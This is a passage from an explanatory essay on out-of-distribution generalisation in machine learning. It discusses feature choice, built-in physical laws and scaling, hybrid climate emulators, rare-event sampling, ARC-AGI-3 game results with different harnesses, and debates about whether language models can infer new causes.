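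The probe was best on familiar questions but little better than guessing after the currency changed, presumably because it had relied on patterns specific to the old format. Across five tasks with two changes each, copying activations gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 cases. It helped less on an exam covering many subjects, where researchers knew little about the mechanism.

This method needs the unfamiliar question, so it can provide a warning during use but not a forecast. It also checks only whether the model is following its usual procedure. If a question required a mechanism the model had never learned, the model could follow that procedure, give a wrong answer and still pass the check.

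Researchers have also used internal evidence to design inputs that should make a model fail. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who inspected the attention patterns behind a counting task and built a "visual illusion" that exploited them. The researchers did forecast a failure, but they designed it to fit a mechanism they had already studied. In the bracket experiment, the researchers knew the competing rules in advance and could compare hundreds of similar networks, which is rarely possible in practice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

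A forecast of this kind depends on knowing what the unfamiliar cases require. For example, someone who finds that an orbit network fits ellipses will see a problem only if they know that passing objects can disturb a planet's orbit. Interpretation also cannot recover a mechanism that training never supplied, such as gravity in a model trained only on balls moving at constant speed.

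## Architectures, representations and data that supply the mechanism

When training data contain too little evidence of a mechanism, developers can try to supply the mechanism before anyone uses the model. They can describe the inputs differently, build a known law into the network, join the network to a conventional physics program, or add examples in which the mechanism operates. Each remedy requires someone to know something about the mechanism, or at least where to look for it.

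### Choosing the inputs

The sine experiment showed that the choice of inputs can determine how a model extrapolates. Aguilar and colleagues tested the same idea on four problems from the natural sciences. One was to predict the length of a planet's year, using the same exoplanets as their check based on sparse equations. If T is the year in Earth years, a the planet's distance from its star in Earth–Sun distances, and M the star's mass relative to the Sun's, Kepler's third law is T = a^1.5/M^0.5. Taking logarithms gives

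log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M

For a star as heavy as the Sun, the last term is zero and the law is a straight line with slope 3/2.

| Distance, a | Year, T | log a | log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.008 | −1.40 | −2.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The two closest planets are enough to find the slope, which is (2.10 − 0.90)/(1.40 − 0.60) = 1.5. Extending the line then gives the right year for the other two.

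The researchers trained models on the 1,881 planets closest to their stars and tested them on the other 481. A linear model given logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 and had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9% on those planets, not much better than the 79.0% of a network given the original values. Both networks had errors below 7% on planets within the training range. As in the researchers' test on x², the network given logarithms did not continue the straight line beyond its training data.

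A similar result held for reaction rates in a simulated system of two chemicals, where the rate at which each concentration changed depended partly on the product of the two concentrations. A linear model given this product as an input had no measurable error at concentrations outside the training range. A neural network with the same inputs had an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.4% for a network given only the concentrations.

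For the DNA problem, small transformers were trained on yeast to tell whether a stretch of 300 letters codes for a protein, then tested on five other organisms. On a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two standard designs scored 0.459 and 0.445 for the tuberculosis bacterium. The researchers then supplied three features that biologists already knew: coding DNA has a three-letter rhythm, contains few "stop" signals, and would produce a typical mix of amino acids. Adding these features raised the score to 0.750 for the tuberculosis bacterium and to between 0.839 and 0.960 for the other four organisms. It also raised the score on yeast, the training organism, from 0.776 to 0.962.

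The last problem was to recognise tumours in images of lymph node tissue, which hospitals stain in slightly different colours. On the same kind of score, a network trained on images from three hospitals reached 0.998 at those hospitals but only 0.754 at a new one. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the score at the new hospital to 0.984, and standardising the colour channels of each image raised it to 0.987. The physics of dyes therefore added nothing beyond removing the colour differences between hospitals.

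Aguilar and colleagues conclude that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. They use "necessary" loosely, since they count a helpful bias from earlier training, such as TimesFM's preference for repeating patterns, as another way of supplying the right description. The type of model must also suit the features, and the data must cover enough combinations of them. In tests with several repeating variables, the number of examples needed was roughly 4^d for d variables, or 256 for four and 65,536 for eight.

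Supplying only some of the correct features can be worse than supplying none. When four variables interacted, supplying sines and cosines for only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the training range, compared with 0.35 for the raw values.

### Building in a law

Developers can also design a network to obey a law whatever its parameter values. Much of this work concerns networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from molecules in many orientations, whereas an equivariant network has the symmetry built in.

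Energy conservation can also be built in. The network predicts only the energy E, and software calculates the force on each atom from how E changes as the atom moves, F = −dE/dx. Moving the atoms around and back to their starting positions then takes no net work, so the predicted forces cannot create energy. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that predicting forces directly is two to three times faster and sometimes more accurate on benchmarks, but that simulations using those forces no longer conserve energy.

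The guarantee is only that the forces match the predicted energy, and both can still be wrong. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) illustrates this with two artificial models of a pair of atoms. Both models predict the same slightly wrong forces. The first model's energies are also slightly wrong, but they match its forces exactly. The second looks more accurate because its energies are perfect, but they do not match its forces, so it breaks energy conservation.

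A looser method is to penalise a network during training for violating a known equation:

loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the equation

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Software can calculate the violation at inputs without measurements, so the penalty can guide a network beyond its training range. The penalty makes the network more likely to satisfy the equation but does not guarantee that it will.

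If the equation is wrong, the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Suppose air resistance reduces a falling ball's acceleration to 9.8 − 0.01v² metres per second squared, where v is its speed, but the developer penalises any departure from 9.8. At 2 metres per second the true acceleration is 9.76, so data from slow balls barely reveal the mistake. At 25 metres per second it is 3.55. If the training data contain no balls that fast, only the penalty applies there, pushing the prediction towards 9.8. Even with accurate data at that speed, squared errors and λ = 1 would give a compromise of about 6.7. Aguilar and colleagues note that such networks help when the assumed structure is right and do worse otherwise.

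A correct constraint can occasionally cause problems too. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) searched for stable arrangements of titanium atoms, starting from a symmetrical arrangement that is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network correctly predicts zero force there, so the search never leaves the starting arrangement. A network without the constraint makes small errors that push the atoms towards a more stable arrangement.

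### Built-in structure compared with scale

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with more computation have tended to overtake systems with built-in human knowledge. On this view, a large enough network will learn symmetries from data, and building them in as constraints will eventually limit its performance.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested this by varying architecture and scale together. They trained four network architectures on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the loss was proportional to C^−γ, where C is the training compute. The exponents imply the following compute requirements.

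| How the network handles rotation | Exponent γ | Extra computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| Symmetry with simple vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Symmetry through distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| Symmetry with more detailed geometry | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The advantage of built-in symmetry therefore grew with scale, the opposite of what Sutton's argument suggests. A penalty for breaking the symmetry did not provide the same benefit. It left the exponent almost unchanged, and it required five rotated copies of each molecule, which multiplied the computation by six.

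Trikha and colleagues found a similar difference in models of materials. Ten times as much data reduced the loss of EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, to 57% of its previous value, and that of a plain transformer to 89%. Ten times as many parameters reduced the losses to 41% and 76%, respectively. The transformer results are weak evidence, though, because the researchers lacked the computing power to train the transformers fully, and many of these models had learned only to predict zero force on every atom.

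Bigi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about networks without rotational symmetry. Their largest network, with 730 million parameters, scored 0.924 for identifying stable materials, compared with 0.925 for the best constrained model. It also had the lowest error on a measure of crystal vibrations. On another benchmark, a version with 190 million parameters had the lowest energy errors on all seven sets of molecules and the lowest force errors on five.

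The training setups may explain much of the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network had a basic design, fit on one processor, and trained on each example only once in the main experiments. Bigi and colleagues used a more elaborate design and trained it for longer. In the materials tests, they also averaged its predictions over many rotations, which restored some of the missing symmetry.

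They too relied only partly on scale. They estimate that a network can learn how rotation works from about 20,000 orientations, which a large dataset can provide. But the software can list 30 neighbouring atoms in about 2.7 × 10³² physically equivalent orders, so they built that symmetry into the network. They also recommend calculating the final forces from the energy, because networks that predict forces directly often do worse in practical simulations even when their test errors are equally low.

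All these comparisons concern laws that operate throughout the training data, and they mostly test on similar cases. They show that scale can replace a constraint when examples of it are plentiful, but they do not show that it can when examples are missing.

### Joining a network to a physics solver

In NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model of the atmosphere, a conventional solver calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations. A neural network trained on past weather corrects for processes too small for the solver's grid, such as cloud formation. The solver's equations hold in any climate, but the learned corrections may not hold in climates unlike the one the network was trained on.

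*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared NeuralGCM with ACE2, a purely learned climate emulator, on regional trends from 1981 to 2014. Both models received observed sea temperatures and sea ice. ACE2 matched or outperformed NeuralGCM on many of the trends, including warming at different heights outside the tropics. The researchers suggest that a hybrid like NeuralGCM can create its own problems, because the network may have to compensate for errors in the solver as well as for missing processes.

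The comparison was not quite equal, because ACE2 received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and NeuralGCM did not. Both models had also trained on much of the period. Carbon dioxide rises almost every year, so a network can use it as a proxy for the date and learn what the weather was like at each date. When researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, a version of ACE2 did not warm at the expected rate, even though the simulated oceans were still warming.

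*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) withheld carbon dioxide from all the models it compared. The models trained mostly on weather up to 2014 and then simulated the years to 2024. NeuralGCM and several purely learned models captured the recent warming fairly well, but a version of ACE2 underestimated it. The researchers then raised all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 degrees Celsius, which physics-based models predict should warm the land even more than the sea.

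| Model | Type | Response over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Extra warming, as expected |
| DLESyM | Purely learned | Extra warming, as expected |
| ArchesWeather | Purely learned | Warming, but nothing extra |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Purely learned | Cooling |

Most of the purely learned models failed this test, which favours the hybrid, but DLESyM shows that a solver is not essential. DLESyM's inputs may have helped, because it fills in land areas with nearby sea temperatures, and these filled-in values rose along with the rest.

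*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) provides further evidence that hybrids can simulate a warmer climate. It describes a hybrid whose learned part was trained only on simulations with present-day sea temperatures. With seas 4 degrees warmer, the hybrid ran stably for a simulated decade and accurately reproduced the changes in circulation and extreme rainfall.

### Data that separate the causes

Developers can also make better use of the data they have. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, hid up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step so that the emulator could not depend on any single one. The emulator had about 800 million parameters and trained on the same weather data as before. Masking reduced its underestimate of recent warming from 0.28 to 0.18 degrees per decade, which is still a sizeable error.

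New data solved a harder version of the problem. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen and fallen together in the data used to train earlier versions of ACE, so those versions could not separate their effects. One predicted that land would cool as the sea warmed. Another, given a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, almost immediately produced the climate that should have taken years to develop.

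Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran nine new five-year simulations with a physics-based model. They raised the sea temperature by 1 degree a year and reset carbon dioxide to a random level every 30 days. An emulator trained on these simulations and some of the earlier data worked in both situations where earlier emulators had failed, despite having about 25% fewer training examples. They also built energy conservation into the emulator, but found that it still needed the new simulations to separate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide. Experiments that switch off genes help cell models in the same way.

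*Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) chooses an emulator's training simulations by calculating how its error on the scenarios of interest depends on the emissions in those simulations, then adjusting the emissions to reduce that error.

### Manufacturing rare events

To make their artificial storms, Hakim and Agrawal started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. They looked for a small change in the initial weather that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US east coast in 2012. They ran NeuralGCM forwards, calculated how each part of the initial weather affected the outcome, adjusted the initial weather slightly and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting storm turned west towards the coast and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, stronger than Sandy's 940 hPa.

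Most of the important changes were in the surrounding weather, not in the hurricane. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the same result, so the search was far more efficient than chance. The search does not show how likely such a storm is.

The generator also cannot represent a hurricane's core, because its grid points are about 300 km apart. When it simulated the real Fiona, the central pressure was at first about 985 to 990 hPa, compared with an observed 930 to 935 hPa. A model trained on its artificial storms might learn how a hurricane merges with other weather systems, but not how strong winds develop around the core.

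Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, also estimated probabilities, for heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. They trained an AI emulator on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and then ran 400 PlaSim simulations. At set times, the emulator forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave, and an algorithm copied those and stopped many of the others. To keep the probabilities correct, the algorithm gave each copy less weight, so four copies of one simulation would each count for a quarter.

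The method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only for heatwaves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, the method was generally about 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, though by one measure the gain in France was much smaller. When the emulator generated heatwaves on its own, it got the frequencies wrong even for events expected every decade or so. The combination worked because PlaSim generated all the heatwaves and the emulator only helped choose which simulations to continue.

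A generator can therefore supply rare outcomes, but only of the mechanisms it contains. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether PlaSim's rare heatwaves resemble real ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their emulator inherits the errors of the physics-based model that produced its training data.

### Targeted data or more scale

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI after eight months, argues that language models need targeted data more than scale. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Ho thinks these models generalise poorly because existing datasets barely cover most economically important skills, and that Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on filling the gaps. Ho is starting a business to sell such data, beginning with bioinformatics and everyday laboratory work, so has a financial interest in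 the argument.

Ho's main example is that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at only about 30% of complex bioinformatics analyses. That shows a weakness but not its cause, and a stronger general model might do better without specialised data. Ho's point about the kind of data needed is more persuasive. A recording of a skilled person at work shows one good way to do a job, but not how the alternatives would have turned out. More recordings of the same kind would not show this either, just as more records of treated patients may not show what would happen if doctors treated everyone.

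Sutton's argument counts less against targeted data than against built-in laws, because general methods need data too. The disagreement is mainly about how well a broadly trained model can perform a task without examples of it. Oh and Gobet's results on new psychology experiments support the case for scale, but their larger models could draw on ordinary text. The climate emulators had no such source, and their data did not separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature until Clark and colleagues varied the two independently.

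## Inferring an unfamiliar mechanism during use

A model can also get evidence of a mechanism after training. A language model can refer to whatever is in its context, such as recent text, images and results, and reason about it while its parameters stay fixed. If it can also act, it can collect evidence it lacks.

### Choosing an action that separates two rules

Like an experimental scientist, a model can observe, propose a rule, act to test it, and revise the rule if its prediction fails. Suppose a model is playing a game without instructions. The screen shows a row with a red block on the left, a yellow square in the middle and a blue block on the right. The model clicks the red block three times, and each time the block moves one step to the right, which at least two rules could explain.

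| Next action | Rule 1: a clicked block moves right | Rule 2: a clicked block moves towards the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Click the red block again | It moves right | It moves right |
| Click the blue block | It moves right | It moves left |

The two rules predict the same results for the moves so far. One click on the blue block will distinguish them, while more clicks on the red block will do so only once it reaches the yellow square. Aguilar and colleagues' bound does not prevent the blue click from distinguishing the rules, because that click produces data from outside the original window.

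Choosing actions well matters more when there are more candidate rules. With 16 candidates, a player who eliminates half the remaining rules with each action needs four actions, while a player who tests the rules one at a time may need 15.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, software that makes a language model follow this procedure explicitly. The model decides which parts of the screen are objects and writes the game's rules as a program. It then checks the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan the next moves.

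### Games without stated rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test the ability to infer an unfamiliar mechanism while using it. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two people had completed.

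The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions taken by a typical successful person / actions taken by the model)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the person on the first of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for the game.

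In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the Foundation's study of 160 runs by two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%. These models often identified what a single action did but could not combine such observations into a rule. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first.

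The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a key-matching game as the arcade game Breakout because the layout looked vaguely similar, and it wasted its moves as a result. TimesFM made the same kind of error when it continued a polynomial as a sine wave.

Scores then rose quickly. The last column of the table gives results from setups that preserve more of a model's reasoning between moves.

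| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the Foundation's December results.

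These results show that current models can infer rules they were not told. It is less certain how far those rules were missing from training. The designers kept the private games unlike the public ones and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games, but they built every game from familiar elements such as objects, symmetry, gravity and bouncing. The task is therefore closer to combinatorial generalisation aided by feedback than to discovering a wholly absent mechanism.

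### Size, training and test setup

The companies do not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the improvement came from size. Other things seem to have mattered a great deal. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that scores on an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, stayed low through years of growth in model size and training data. Scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Models without this training still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026.

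A model's strength on other tasks is also an imperfect guide to its performance on these games. Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Anthropic's Fable 5.2 over its Opus 5.5 for the hardest tasks in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that the earlier Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the games, while the Fable-class models of the time scored about 20%.

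The Foundation credited Opus 5's result to better logical reasoning. Another possible reason, according to The Decoder, is that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Results on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning give this some support, because Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

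Training on thousands of similar games could teach a model which rules are likely in a private game and how to test them, though it would not reveal the actual rules. This inductive bias would be useful for games of this kind but might not help with an unfamiliar chemical reaction.

The effect of the test setup is easier to measure, because the model stays the same. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

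| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model therefore scored from 38.6% to 99.9%. More reasoning helped a lot in the standard setup, where it also lowered the total cost because the model finished in fewer moves, but it made almost no difference in the adapted setup.

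The software around Astra, which developers call a harness, explains only part of its higher score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the harness rather than the model. The adapted harness preserves the model's conclusions, but the model still has to reach them. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games in compact logical rules and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

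Some harnesses give the model more help. One from Duke University lets a model search its full history with code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

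GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the usual way and 95.4% with Schema, another harness, although Zeng and colleagues let the model replay once any games that went badly and kept the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and developers can study them in advance. Even so, the gap shows how much an existing model can gain from writing down its rule and checking it.

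The Foundation's annual competition also shows that a good method can make up for much of the difference between models. Its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that can run offline, and so without the leading commercial models. This score can't be compared exactly with those in the table above because the competition uses its own private games.

### Judging a program without running it

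Models do much worse when they must predict an outcome without trying anything. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task, a report on its data and two machine-learning programs written to solve it, and asked which program would perform better. Across 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

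The researchers tested the effect of size by comparing five Qwen models with 4 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 billion parameters. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 reason before it answered raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3%. The Qwen models came from different versions, and at least one was a specialised coding model, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of size.

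Zheng and colleagues blame the training text, which contains much code but usually with trivial inputs and seldom with a record of how the code performed on a large dataset. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such records and retraining a model.

Even running both programs on held-back data and choosing the one with the better score identified the eventual winner only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek's 61.5% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the accuracy of such a trial. The trial takes hours and the prediction takes seconds, so Zheng and colleagues combined them. Their agent proposes ten programs, predicts which is best and runs only that one. It reached its best results six times as fast as an agent that ran every program, and it outperformed more of the human competitors on the same tasks.

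### The case for agents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that better models alone cannot solve problems of this kind. Some questions depend on information missing from both the model's parameters and its input, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Others require exact calculations that networks do unreliably. In both cases, they argue, no practical adjustment to the parameters will produce the right answer, a limit they call the parameter coverage ceiling.

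Their remedy is an agent that diagnoses why a case is unfamiliar, chooses a suitable response, uses a resource outside the model and checks the result. It would run a search for yesterday's news and use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication. If the check failed, it would try another approach. They see such agents as complementing better models, not replacing them.

They acknowledge that their formal result is true by construction, since a system with extra resources can do whatever those resources make possible. The practical issue is whether the resources contain the missing evidence. A search finds only what somebody has recorded. In the example of the four patient types, no search would reveal that the treatment helps type 2 patients, because none has ever received it. A hospital would have to treat some of them to find out whether it works.

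An agent's advantage over a passive model depends on which experiments are possible and safe. Experimenting is easy in ARC-AGI-3 because the game waits for each move and mistakes have minor consequences. A doctor has to consider the patient's safety, and a forecaster cannot create a record-breaking storm to test a model.

### Inventing a cause

In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, the "jump" to new premises that proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy argues that science needs this ability. He accepts that models are good at induction, which finds a general pattern in many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which works out what follows from given rules.

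The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began, Newton's laws fitted nearly every measurement. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein instead imagined someone in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects released in the box seem to fall exactly as they would under gravity, and Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically equivalent.

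Zahavy thinks that a modern model could derive the rest of Einstein's theory from his assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions, because it has no physical experience. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which a model can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

The difficulty is real, because Newton's and Einstein's theories make almost the same predictions for slow objects in weak gravity, so better predictions within that range give little reason to prefer Einstein's. However, one historical case cannot establish that language models are incapable of such a step. Einstein also had a clue in the existing data. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. Newton's theory allowed for this match but did not explain it. A model that searched for unexplained coincidences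 as well as errors might have found it.

ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the broadest version of the claim. Zahavy says that the earlier ARC puzzles test the logical part of abduction, since they give too few examples for statistical inference and no rules to deduce from. Models now also do this kind of reasoning well in ARC-AGI-3's interactive games. But the games reward a correct guess within minutes, while Einstein waited years for the decisive measurements.

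AI's mathematical results in 2026 are harder to interpret. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and a result by OpenAI on the equations of fluid flow. These results go far beyond repeating the training data, but Zahavy's account would also predict them, because a proof derives a new result from known rules. The axioms already determine whether the result is true, and each step can be checked without an experiment. By contrast, several consistent laws of nature may fit every measurement made so far.

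Still, finding a difficult proof is rarely mechanical. Mathematicians often have to invent a definition or an intermediate claim that nobody had thought of, and Zahavy says that mathematics needs the jump as well. If AI proofs contain such inventions, they weaken the claim that models are structurally incapable of the jump, but they would not show that a model can choose the right premises for physics. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is more relevant, but solving a problem within an accepted theory is different from replacing the theory.

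Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this more directly by training a model only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Such a model could not have learned the theory from a textbook.

The year the training data ends affects what the test would show. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so a training set that ended in 1911 would contain the jump that Zahavy considers out of reach. The model would still have to connect gravity with the curvature of space and time and find the correct equations, which took Einstein until 1915. Success would be remarkable, but Zahavy could attribute much of it to deduction. A training set that ended in 1906 would test whether the model could make the jump.

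If the model failed, the reason would be unclear. Much less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might just be weak at physics. Researchers could check this by also removing an earlier discovery from the training data and testing whether the model can find it. They would have to exclude old books with modern introductions and avoid prompts that reveal the hardest part of the answer, such as asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time.
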